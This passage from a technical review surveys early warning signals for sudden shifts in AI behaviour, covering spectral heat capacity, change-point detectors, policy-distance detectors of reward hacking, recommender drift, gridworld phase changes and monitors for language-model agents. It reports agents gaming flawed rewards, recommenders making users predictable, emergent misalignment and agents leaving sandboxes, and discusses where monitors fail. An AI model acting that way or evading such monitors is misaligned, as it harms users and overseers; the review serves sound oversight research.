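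Jumps between two stable states are harder to classify. Physicists distinguish second-order transitions, in which the existing state gradually loses stability, from first-order ones, in which another state becomes more favourable while the existing one is still stable. For example, water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something triggers freezing. If a system leaves the old state while that state is still stable, it needn't slow down first. But if it stays until the old state loses all stability, it reaches a fold, and it does slow down beforehand. So the size of a jump doesn't determine whether it gives advance signs.

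It isn't clear which kind of transition is typical of neural networks. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proves that the trade-off between prediction error and model complexity in the training loss produces a second-order transition in networks with one hidden layer and a first-order one in deeper networks. Modern networks are deep, so this result is discouraging for alarms that rely on critical slowing down. But the theorem concerns the training loss, and an agent's behaviour can change suddenly for other reasons.

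Even a fold may give no sign in the quantity being recorded. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found collapses in fairly simple ecological models where the usual statistics gave no warning. Before a fold, a system with several variables slows down along one particular direction, and a variable that doesn't change along that direction fluctuates as it did before. An impact measure that counts displaced objects, for example, may stay steady while a robot's policy is becoming unstable in how it treats people.

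In some models the bowl gets narrower instead of flatter as the tipping point approaches, so variance and autocorrelation both fall, and an alarm that requires them to rise will miss the tipping point. False alarms are also possible. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the warning signs but never have a critical transition.

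*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 15 sets of simulated and real series. It scored each method by the probability that it ranks a series heading for a tipping point above one that isn't, so guessing scores 0.5. One method, the trend in variance, averaged 0.572. In a model of Atlantic Ocean circulation, it scored 0.925 when the circulation gradually lost stability but 0.270, much worse than guessing, when fast outside change tipped it. The test was hard, with short series and negative examples that moved towards a tipping point without reaching it.

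The paper's own method, a neural network trained on simulated tipping points, averaged 0.661 when given only the series being tested. When it was also given two other runs of the same system, labelled with their distance from the tipping point, it averaged 0.838. On the simulated systems it also received extra variables, and some of these variables carried information about the changing conditions. A developer with records of earlier training runs that went wrong may therefore be much better placed than one who relies on a general-purpose statistic. On brain recordings before epileptic seizures, every method performed close to chance.

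### Watching losses move together

In their 2026 preprint *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer proposed a warning sign designed for neural networks. They reasoned that a new skill affects many examples at once, whereas memorising one example affects only that one. When training first finds a direction in which many examples improve together, their losses should begin to fluctuate together. This may happen before the average loss drops, because the network may not yet have moved far enough in that direction for the skill to work.

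To measure this, they choose a fixed set of examples, the probe set, and record the loss on each one at regular intervals during training. Over a sliding window of these records they compute the covariance matrix, whose entry for examples *i* and *j* shows how strongly the two losses vary together. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on of this matrix are the sizes of its independent patterns of fluctuation. If all are equal, nothing is coordinated. If one is much larger than the rest, many losses are moving in step. The spectral heat capacity is the variance of the eigenvalues:

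$$\text{SHC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\lambda_i - \bar\lambda\right)^2$$

A companion number, the participation ratio, estimates how many patterns are active:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If the losses on four examples each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation ρ, the spectral heat capacity is 3ρ² and the participation ratio is 4/(1 + 3ρ²). As ρ rises from 0 to 0.9, the spectral heat capacity rises from 0 to 2.43 and the participation ratio falls from 4 to 1.17. The method takes little compute because it only requires running the network on the probe set from time to time.

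Hennick and Corlouer argue formally that the spectral heat capacity rises before two kinds of transition. The first is a second-order transition, in which the network becomes less stable in certain directions and the fluctuations grow. The second is one kind of first-order transition, in which training has to find a narrow valley in the loss and then follows it down. If they are right, the measure would give warning of some jumps that critical slowing down misses.

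They tested it on four changes whose timing they could establish independently. The first was learning in deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network that theorists can analyse. The second was grokking, where a network memorises its training examples and only much later, rather suddenly, learns the general rule. The third was the formation of induction heads, the components a language model uses to continue a repeated pattern. The fourth was emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. The measure gave an early sign of all four with practically no tuning.

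That range is promising, but Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, points out that the preprint omits lead times, the rate of false alarms, calibration and a comparison with simpler signals. Howe had also built a spectral probe that needed no labels and, in validation, warned of grokking 34,200 steps ahead. It then failed a preregistered test because it gave false alarms on runs where the model never learned the rule, and within individual runs it had mostly been reacting to the experimenter's interventions. Howe's probe was a different measure, so its failure doesn't refute spectral heat capacity, but it shows that such a signal can look good before anyone tests it on runs without a sudden change.

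A commenter on the proposal asked whether the measure tracks sudden changes, since one eigenvalue might also come to dominate while a network gradually learns a skill. A small calculation suggests that it would. Suppose the losses on four examples each fall by 0.1 per record over a window of 20 records, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. Any two of the losses then have a correlation of 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, even though nothing sudden happens. If learning continues at that pace, the reading will be high but flat, so a rule that looks for spikes would respond mainly when the pace changes. It would still respond if gradual learning sped up for a while. Subtracting each example's own trend would remove much of this effect, but perhaps also part of the signal.

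The measure also depends on the scale of the loss fluctuations. If every loss fluctuates twice as widely but the correlations stay the same, the eigenvalues become four times as large and the spectral heat capacity 16 times as large. A higher learning rate could cause this. The participation ratio would not change, so it is a useful check on whether a spike reflects coordination or just more noise.

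The preprint and the commenter both raise concerns about the choice of probe set. The commenter wondered how anyone would pick examples that catch every skill related to scheming. A change that doesn't affect the loss on any probe example doesn't change the reading. For a reinforcement learning agent, a team would also have to choose a replacement for the loss, perhaps the return in a fixed set of test rooms.

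### Waiting for a known component

Some changes have a specific forerunner. An induction head relies on a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, and raised an alarm when the previous-token head reached a set strength. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the model could copy repeated patterns, or about 15% of the training needed to reach that ability. The best rule based on training loss ordered the runs just as accurately, but its median lead time was 50 steps.

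The alarm did not go off in any of the ten runs where Howe had removed the repetition from the training data, so that induction could not develop. Howe then designed a language in which previous-token heads are useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was again impossible. When the alarm also required an early trace of copying behaviour at the same time, all ten false alarms disappeared, and in the runs where induction did develop, the combined alarm still went off a median of 1,900 steps beforehand. This approach gives better evidence of lead time than any general statistic discussed so far, but it covers one skill in small models and requires already knowing the forerunner, which nobody has identified for most of the behaviour that safety researchers worry about.

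A more general kind of warning sign may precede grokking. Xu (2026) reports in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that, in earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, the curvature of the loss in directions away from the training path grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the network learned the rule. Training loss and accuracy showed no advance sign. But artificially raising the curvature didn't make the transition happen sooner, so high curvature alone doesn't mean that a transition is coming.

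### Change-point detection

A change-point detector has a more modest aim, which is to recognise as soon as possible that readings now come from a different distribution. A classic method is Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here *z* is the standard score of each reading and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a limit. With *k* at 0.5 and a limit of 5, a lasting rise to *z* = 1.5 adds 1 to *S* at each reading and triggers the alarm at the sixth reading, although no single reading would look unusual alone.

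*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) presents a change-point detector for teams of agents that learn together. In the test, a speaker agent saw the colour of a goal and sent a message to a listener agent, which had to move to the matching landmark. Halfway through training, after 20,000 episodes, the researchers changed either the landmark colours or the rule for which landmark earned the reward.

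Their detector averages the return over the last eight episodes and keeps a running value that grows when this average moves abruptly in either direction. It then compares the ten latest running values with earlier ones using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. The gap ranges from 0 to 1 and must exceed 0.92 to raise an alarm, so the two samples must hardly overlap.

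| Detector | Delay, reward change | Delay, colour change | Flags before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 251 episodes | 262 episodes | 8 to 11 |
| Without the middle step | 104 episodes | 52 episodes | about 300 |
| Raw returns only | Missed in 2 of 3 runs | Missed in 2 of 3 runs | 0 or nearly 0 |

The researchers imposed the changes from outside, so nothing in the earlier returns could have signalled them, and every flag before the change was a false alarm. The result in the second row is therefore much weaker than it looks, because a detector that goes off about 300 times in 20,000 episodes, or once every 67 on average, would flag the change within roughly that time by chance. The full method went off about once in 2,000 episodes, so a delay of around 250 is real evidence of detection. But this evidence comes from three runs for each kind of change, and for the colour change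 the researchers chose the settings using the same three runs.

A detector of this sort recognises a change in returns only after the change has begun. If it instead monitors something that reliably changes first, like the previous-token head, it still detects that change late, but there can be hundreds of steps left to act before the later change. This use doesn't require knowing whether the system is near a fold, but it does require showing that the one change regularly precedes the other.

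### What a lone spike could mean

At step 540 the box-carrying robot's impact reading jumped from 2 to 6, and at the next checkpoint, ten training steps later, it was back at 2. Critical slowing down means that recovery is slower near a tipping point, so how long a spike lasts matters more than the spike itself. If the robot's policy had been close to a tipping point, with φ at 0.98 per training step, 82% of the jump would have remained at that checkpoint and the reading would have been about 5.3. The quick recovery is therefore evidence against a nearby tipping point. The team could also test recovery directly by slightly disturbing the weights in a copy of the network and timing how long training takes to undo the damage.

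The spike could instead have been a brief visit to another stable way of behaving. Ecologists call repeated visits flickering, and treat them as a sign that the system can reach a second stable state. The robot may have tried shoving things aside, stopped, and then returned to it permanently at step 600. If so, the spike was a true warning, but one visit is weak evidence. Repeated visits, with readings clustered around 2 and 6, would be much stronger evidence.

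If something outside the robot caused the spike, such as a chair left in the doorway, the spike gives no information about the policy. A spike in spectral heat capacity would be ambiguous for a different reason. It could come from a new skill, from faster learning of a skill that had been developing gradually, or from a larger learning rate.

A change-point detector would probably not trigger on the reading at step 540, because one outlier among ten readings changes the gap in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test above by only about 0.1. The lasting rise at step 600 would trigger it, but only at about step 690, when nearly all of the ten latest readings were high. By then the robot would have been breaking vases for 90 training steps.

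The easiest way to narrow down the explanations is to rerun the saved checkpoint from step 540 in its usual rooms with new random seeds. If it shoves the chairs aside again, the policy did change briefly. If it doesn't, the spike came from chance or from the room.

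## Evidence from gridworlds and simulators

The box-carrying robot is invented, and so is the 60-step warning its impact reading gave before the vases broke. With real agents in simulators, researchers have recorded policy distances, drift in the environment and the complexity of the agent's network, but mostly during or after a change in behaviour. They have seldom checked whether these measures changed before the behaviour did.

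### Distance from a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in 2022. With five of them, the true reward fell as networks grew. The fall was sudden in four cases, three in the traffic simulator and one in a simulated COVID epidemic, and gradual in the fifth, an insulin controller.

Their results suggest that growing disagreement between the flawed reward and the true one is an unreliable warning sign. They compared a checkpoint from the first 1% of training with the checkpoint that had the highest flawed reward, using 30 episodes of each. The two rewards were less correlated at the later checkpoint, but the correlation usually stayed high even when the agent was exploiting the flaw. It was negative only for the highway merge where the designers rewarded speed instead of short commutes. In another test, the researchers let traffic agents control their acceleration more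 finely. The true reward fell while the flawed reward stayed about the same, so monitoring the training reward would not have revealed the problem.

Their detectors instead use a policy's distance from a trusted one. The researchers judged the detectors mainly by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, so it can't be used to choose one.

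| Task and flaw in the reward | Acceptable policies | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 3 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed recorded only near the ramp | 7 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed instead of commute time | 16 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 3 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
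| COVID, political cost left out | 7 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task. On the merge task, large networks learned to park on the ramp. Anyone watching the simulation would notice this, but the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence did little better than guessing.

On the COVID task, the agent chose each day whether to tighten, loosen or keep the social distancing rules. The larger network tightened them earlier, before the public could see many signs of infection. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 45.2%, slightly worse than guessing, while the range of the Hellinger distance scored 88.1%. This may be because the policies agreed on most days and disagreed strongly on only a few, so averaging hid the disagreement.

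These percentages are imprecise because each task had only 10 to 23 policies. Six problematic and seven acceptable policies make 42 pairs, so 45.2% means the detector ranked 19 pairs correctly, and 88.1% means 37. If scores were random, the AUROC for that many policies would have a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. On the bottleneck task, each of the three acceptable policies appears in a third of the pairs, so one unusual acceptable policy could change the result by up to 33 points. No test showed how to choose between the mean and the range without labelled examples of bad policies.

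One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the others. The team then left out the ambiguous policies, which were probably the ones closest to the sudden drop and so the ones an early warning would most need to classify correctly.

Every policy in the comparison had finished training, so even a perfect score would show detection rather than early warning. To test for early warning on the same task, someone could order the policies by network size and check whether the distance from the trusted policy rises in the last few acceptable networks before the drop. AUROC can't show this because it doesn't depend on that order.

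### Drift in the users of a recommender

A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied what happens when a change in the training method makes a recommender do more to make its users predictable. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in an algorithm's input data caused by its own behaviour.

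In a simulated news service, a user arrives at each step, the recommender picks which type of article to put at the top, and the user clicks on something. Showing a topic always increases interest in it among users of that type. Users who like the top article become more likely to return, and the others become less likely to. Some drift therefore happens with any recommender.

The researchers trained some recommenders in the ordinary way and others with population-based training, which runs several learners at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. They used 20 recommenders and made replacements every 10 steps, still judging the recommenders only on accuracy.

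The researchers measured two kinds of environment drift. They measured drift in users' interests by the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, between each user type's initial and current interests. They measured drift in the user base by the KL divergence between the initial and current mix of user types. In 20 trials with matched random seeds, population-based training raised accuracy sooner. It also made interests drift faster and further and the user base change faster.

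Recommenders from population-based training caused less drift than ordinary ones with the same accuracy when that accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. A team using drift as an early warning, and comparing the two kinds of recommender at the same accuracy, would have concluded from its early readings that population-based training was safer. Comparing them at the same number of steps would have given a different impression, because population-based training reached high accuracy sooner.

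The user-base reading can also reach a maximum. The mix of users typically collapsed to a single type after a few hundred steps. If the mix started with ten equally common types, its KL divergence from the original after the collapse would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and nothing the recommender did next could raise it.

The experiment is good evidence that a training method can increase drift without a change in the stated goal. It does not measure lead time, because drift was the outcome and the researchers did not define or date a separate shift in the recommenders' behaviour.

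They also ran very small tests, closer to a forecast, of whether a training method makes agents exploit this kind of drift. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so an agent trained to maximise only its current reward should never cooperate. Agents trained with ordinary policy gradients almost never did, but agents trained with population-based training and a large population often did. The test correctly identified the method that later caused more drift in the news service.

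The researchers also moved learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels in the small test but did not work well in the news service, so the small test's result was falsely reassuring.

### Complexity and the phases of training

Two 2026 papers on a gridworld address timing more directly, because they follow agents through training and define each change in behaviour separately from the measure. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an open 11 × 11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

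The agents usually went through three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left corner and picked up the cheese if it was on the way. Eventually it went straight to the cheese. Behaviour was stable for long periods and changed fairly quickly between phases. If a designer wanted the mouse to seek cheese but stopped training during the second phase, the mouse would have sought the corner instead.

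The researchers measured performance by regret, the difference between the best possible average return and the agent's own. They also estimated the local learning coefficient, or LLC, which indicates how complex the network's solution is. To do this, they let the weights wander randomly near a checkpoint, with forces pulling them back towards low regret and the starting point, and recorded how much worse the resulting policies were:

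$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\text{average regret nearby} - \text{regret at the checkpoint}\bigr)$$

The constant *n*β was 1,000, so an LLC of 28 means that nearby networks had an average regret 0.028 higher than the checkpoint's. A low LLC means that many nearby settings of the weights work about as well as the checkpoint's, which is a sign of a simple solution according to the theory.

Over 25 runs, the mean LLC was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. It climbed rapidly at each transition, as regret fell, whereas the size of the weights rose steadily.

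These results do not show that complexity rises before behaviour changes. Elliott and colleagues report that the LLC rose during transitions, as they had predicted from their theory, but they did not measure a lead time, and a short one would be hard to establish. They count a policy as in a phase when its distance from that phase's ideal behaviour is below 15% of the maximum. Lowering this threshold to 8.5% lengthened the median gap between the first two phases by 43%, so an apparent lead could come from the choice of threshold. The LLC is also hardest to interpret during a transition, when a warning would matter most, because the theory behind the estimate applies near a local minimum of the regret and a network in transition is moving away from one.

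The measure may still detect changes that ordinary tests miss. In one analysis, the researchers estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where regret can't distinguish corner-seeking mice from cheese-seeking mice because both behave perfectly. Yet the transition between the two behaviours often appeared as a spike in the LLC or an abrupt change in its slope. The estimates were much noisier than those from the full set of episodes, and the researchers did not evaluate the spikes as alarms. If the effect is reliable, a team could use it to detect a new behaviour that never appears in its test rooms.

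The amount of computation is a problem, however. Each LLC estimate used five chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 episodes per step, or 144 million episodes for a single checkpoint of a very simple agent.

#### Internal changes before and after a shift

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) looks for structure inside the same kind of agent. A susceptibility estimates how the complexity of one part of the network would change if a particular starting position became more common in training.

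In the first phase, when the mouse ignored the cheese, the susceptibilities already separated starting positions by whether a walk up and to the left could reach the cheese. The policy began to use this distinction only in the second phase. The separation could be an early sign of that change. However, a first-phase mouse can expect a reward only from positions where such a walk reaches the cheese, so those positions might stand out whether or not the policy was about to change.

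A few other positions also stood out in the first phase, with susceptibilities about four times as large as those of comparable positions. In one group, the cheese is directly below the top-left corner and the mouse starts somewhere in the top row. In the other, the cheese is one square to the right of that corner and the mouse starts somewhere in the left column. The researchers suspected that these positions help the agent reach the third phase, so they removed them from training. As a control, they removed the mirror-image positions around the bottom-right corner instead.

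| Training positions | Runs | In the third phase by checkpoint 5,000 | In the third phase by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Mirror-image positions removed | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |
| Flagged positions removed | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |

So a measurement from the first phase identified situations that affect a transition much later in training. This is the best evidence in either paper that something measurable comes before a behaviour shift. The measurement can't yet serve as an early warning, because the researchers did not test whether the signal was stronger in runs that would soon reach the third phase, or absent in runs that never would.

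The flagged positions are also ones where a mouse heading for the top-left corner ends up right next to the cheese, so one stray move earns the reward. These positions might therefore be useful for learning even if their large susceptibilities had no special significance. The control doesn't rule this out, because the mirror-image positions don't have the same advantage for a mouse heading for that corner.

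Internal measures can also keep changing after behaviour has settled. During the third phase the policy was nearly fixed, but the LLC fell almost continuously across ten runs, and its rank correlation with training time averaged −0.99. The spread of the susceptibilities also shrank, by a factor of about seven on average. An alarm triggered by either a rise or a fall in these measures could go off repeatedly while the mouse does what its designers want.

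The level of a reading isn't a reliable guide to behaviour either. The typical spread of the susceptibilities was 0.0031 in the second phase, 0.0119 at the start of the third and 0.0022 at the end. By that measure alone, the fully trained cheese-seeking mouse is closer to the corner-seeking mouse of the second phase than to itself at the start of the third.

#### Forecasting from the training settings

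The most precise forecast in these gridworld studies comes from the training settings and needs no monitoring. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of training steps before the first phase gives way to the second:

$$\text{steps} = -180.2 + 687.9\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

Here α is the share of episodes where the cheese can be anywhere and γ is the discount factor. With α at 0.6, the formula gives about 988 steps when γ is 0.98 and about 736 when γ is 0.97. The formula explains 99.3% of the variation in the runs used to fit it, with a relative error of at most 9.1%, but errors could be larger in new settings. In some settings the agents skip the second phase.

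*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict the onset of reward hacking from the initial policy, the order of the training prompts, and settings such as the learning rate. A policy that hacked more at the start did not necessarily reach onset sooner, and one that rarely hacked could discover an exploit and quickly start using it more. Changing the learning rate or prompt order could greatly shift the timing, even with the same initial policy. A low reading before training is therefore only weak evidence that a policy will not hack later, and a threshold tuned on one set of training conditions may not suit another.

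### Bipredictability in deployed agents

Training studies can't say much about an agent whose policy no longer changes. For deployed agents, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, propose a monitor based on how well observations, actions and outcomes predict one another. They call the quantity bipredictability:

$$P = \frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

*S* is the agent's observation, *A* is its action and *S′* is its next observation. *H* is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits. *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing *S* and *A* reduces uncertainty about *S′*. *P* can't exceed 0.5.

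Suppose a robot sees which of two equally likely doors is open and moves left or right at random. If its next observation shows both the open door and its own move, the first observation and the action together determine two bits of outcome. The uncertainties of the observation, action and outcome add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 bits, so *P* is 2/4, or 0.5. If the robot instead always goes through the open door and next observes only which room it is in, the outcome contains one bit and the total is three, so *P* is 1/3. The first observation now determines the action, so the action adds no information. Hafez and colleagues call this kind of reduction in *P* the "informational cost of agency", and their trained agents averaged 0.33.

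A high value isn't necessarily good, because a robot that never moves also scores 0.5 if it faces a light that is on half the time and switches in a perfectly predictable pattern. The monitor therefore checks for values both above and below normal. It also tracks the uncertainty about the outcome given the observation and action, the uncertainty about the observation and action given the outcome, and the difference between the two. None of these quantities measures impact, because none involves a comparison with a world in which the agent did nothing.

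The test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The researchers trained 21 agents with two learning algorithms, froze their policies and ran each for 50 episodes. From episode 15 they introduced one of eight disturbances:

- noise of 1%, 3% or 4% in the agent's actions
- noise of 1% or 3% in its observations
- a force of 5 or 10 newtons on its torso
- a 10% increase in gravity

There were 168 trials in total. The monitor computed its four quantities over 300-step windows, starting a new one every 50 steps. It raised an alarm when any quantity was more than three standard deviations from its average in the first 14 episodes. For comparison, the researchers applied the same rule to the reward.

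| Signal | Disturbances detected | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four quantities | 89.3% | 42 windows (2,100 steps) |
| Bipredictability alone | 73.2% | 74 windows (3,700 steps) |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 windows (9,200 steps) |

The advantage over reward is hard to judge without a false alarm rate. The researchers acknowledge that they did not run a dedicated test on held-out undisturbed episodes. The 36 episodes left after a disturbance begins are enough for 120 windows that don't overlap. If undisturbed readings followed a normal distribution, a single quantity would cross the three-standard-deviation limit by chance in about 28% of trials, and at least one of four unrelated quantities would do so in about 73%. The monitor's quantities are related, so its rate would probably lie between these figures, but overlapping windows add further chances for a false alarm. Some of the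 89.3% could therefore be due to chance, and the monitor has more opportunities for chance alarms than reward does.

For agents trained with one of the two algorithms, the new quantities were nearly twice as sensitive to disturbances as reward was. For agents trained with the other, they were about as sensitive as reward, and the monitor did better only because it combined four signals. A fairer comparison would adjust both thresholds to give the same number of false alarms.

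All three authors work at Semarx Research LLC, and the results they cite from other kinds of system come mostly from their own papers. Independent replication would therefore be more valuable than usual, especially since the reinforcement learning test used only one environment.

Even if the detection rates hold up, they are not evidence of early warning. The researchers imposed each disturbance from outside and measured the delay from its onset. They froze the agents' policies and did not define what would count as a change in the kind of behaviour. The monitor might still warn of a later drop in reward, since its median delay was 142 windows shorter. But the two medians summarise different sets of detections, and the paper does not report how often the monitor's alarm came first within a trial.

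### The missing direct test

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to test whether spikes in a side-effect measure, such as relative reachability or attainable utility, come before a shift in an agent's behaviour. The closest studies look at a different signal or a different event.

The search agent's turn count spiked before its reward collapsed, and Verma draws the general lesson that "Behavioral metrics lead. Outcome metrics lag." But turn count measures the agent's behaviour, so the lesson doesn't carry over to a measure of side effects. Karlov and Kravatskiy scored advance warnings of spikes in a transformer's training loss, not of changes in an agent's behaviour. In *Grounding Insight* (2026), a signal based on changes in an agent's value estimates spiked immediately after rewards and penalties early in learning. Such spikes record what the agent has just learned from,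 so they don't warn of the event in advance.

The parts of a direct test already exist in separate experiments. The gridworlds in Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. contain vases, sushi and boxes that an agent can disturb, but these papers mainly compare agents' behaviour after training. The cheese gridworld has sudden changes in behaviour whose timing is known, but it contains nothing that can break. Until the mouse eats the cheese and the episode ends, it can always walk back to where it was, so undiscounted relative reachability would stay at zero throughout the walk in every phase.

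Adding a few vases to the cheese gridworld would let researchers study side effects and phase changes in the same environment. They could record the side-effect measure at every checkpoint and date the phases as before, from the mouse's movements. The original grid has only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could still compute the policy's performance exactly with a few vases added. They would need to avoid using policy distance as the alarm, because Elliott and colleagues define the phases by policy distance, which would then partly be used to predict itself.

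## Evidence from language models and their agents

Language model agents browse websites, edit files and log into accounts, so they can disturb far more than a simulated mouse on an empty grid. Of the signals researchers have tried on them, only empowerment is close to an impact measure. Most of the others describe the model's probabilities, habits or knowledge.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is the influence an agent has on its own future through its actions. In the original definition, it is the largest mutual information that any way of acting could produce between the agent's actions and what it observes later. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use a version that depends on how the agent actually behaves:

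$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(s_* \mid s, a)}{P(s_* \mid s)}\right]$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the action and *s*∗ is a state that the agent reaches a random number of steps later, with fewer steps more likely. For a single action, the average of this logarithm is the KL divergence of the futures that follow the action from the futures that usually follow the state. The baseline is therefore the agent's own usual behaviour, not inaction.

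Because of that choice, a harmful action that becomes routine during training would score less and less, which matters if the score is used as an alarm. Suppose an agent at a login page reaches the administrator's panel if it types the right password and stays where it is otherwise. A successful login scores 3.3 bits if the agent gets the password right one time in ten, 0.15 bits if it gets it right nine times in ten, and zero if it always succeeds. The average over all actions would rise from 0.47 bits at one success in ten to 1 bit at even odds, then fall back to 0.47 bits at nine in ten, so it would peak in the middle of a shift in behaviour.

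Estimating the two probabilities from text is hard because the same situation can be worded in many ways. Song and colleagues turn each observation and action into a short list of numbers. They train a network to distinguish the observation that came later from observations taken from other runs. The network does this once with only the current observation and once with the action as well, and the difference between the two scores estimates how much the action affected what came later. In text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the true values can be computed, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values.

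Empowerment was high in states with many options, such as a grid with an open route or movable boxes, or a puzzle with its disks spread across the rods. The test most relevant to safety used a shop's administration site, where the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o with one step of memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones, though true empowerment can't be negative, so the minus sign is an estimation error. The difference between valid and invalid entries was clearer for passwords than for usernames, where it was not statistically significant.

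Song and colleagues suggest using such readings to detect agents that gain unauthorised access. They did not test whether a high reading precedes a change in behaviour, and in this case the login was part of the task. The estimate also uses observations from after the action, so a monitor can't complete it when the agent types the password. A login could still give warning of what an agent does with its new access, but someone would have to show that high-scoring logins precede misuse more often than ordinary work.

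On Reddit tasks in the study, one model had high empowerment despite poor results because 40% of its runs left the test site for outside websites. That reading is misleading if empowerment is meant to measure competence, but a safety team would want to know that an agent had left its sandbox. In a retail customer-service test, small models invented invalid tool calls, and the variety of error messages raised their empowerment readings, so an alarm based on them would be false. Empowerment also depends on the prompt. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut it in the gridworld from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, without any change to the model's weights.

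### Growing extremes and falling averages

Policy-change measures are easier to collect, because reinforcement learning software already computes most of the probabilities they need. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a change that the usual averages did not show. For each token, the measure is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under a reference policy. The monitor takes the absolute value and tracks the 95th percentile, which only one token in twenty exceeds. It does this separately for text that follows a tool call, such as a web search, and text that doesn't.

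After tool calls, the 95th percentile grew steadily during training. In text that did not follow a tool call, it stayed level or fell. The average loss, reward, entropy and KL divergence had no corresponding spike. The proposed explanation is that tool results put the agent in situations where the reference policy gives the agent's actions very low probabilities, so even a modest change produces an extreme ratio. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth.

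This growth may not show in the overall averages because they include all the text that doesn't follow a tool call. A change confined to one token in a hundred may also leave the 95th percentile unchanged.

The result supports logging extremes and separating tool use from other text, but it doesn't show how much warning the signal would give. Microsoft reproduced the pattern in small, short experiments and didn't report how many steps passed between the growth and a later failure. The signal also rose gradually, so an alarm that compares each reading with the last hundred could easily miss it.

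Verma says that several signs appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks, including spikes in KL divergence and gradient size, falling entropy, and rewards that become identical across attempts at the same task. As a starting point, Verma suggests an upper limit of about 0.5 for the KL divergence from the reference.

The evidence supports that range only loosely. Verma's catalogue places KL spikes at steps 20 to 50 in runs where outputs lose variety, and a rise in KL at steps 50 to 150 in runs where the model learns to repeat itself for reward. These figures show when the sign tends to appear in a run, but not how long the failure takes to follow. In one coding run, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, which makes a long warning unlikely. Verma also doesn't report how many healthy runs had similar spikes.

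KL can even fall while a model gets worse. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model in five rounds and measured KL from the previous round's policy. By the fourth round, performance on outside tasks had collapsed, although the internal reward had risen from 0.24 to 0.66. The final KL reading had fallen from 0.310 in the first round to 0.066 in the fourth. In the fifth, one very large update ruined the policy and KL reached 0.742, but the KL penalty then pulled it down to 0.055, the lowest final reading. The model was no longer learning by then, so anyone who checked KL only at the end of each round would have thought the fifth was the most stable.

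The largest training run discussed here also gives discouraging evidence, although about loss spikes rather than behaviour. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the pretraining of a 375-billion-parameter language model. The gradient norm (the size of the change the latest data would make to the weights) was informative about a coming loss spike only in the last ten steps before it.

### Turn counts and other habits

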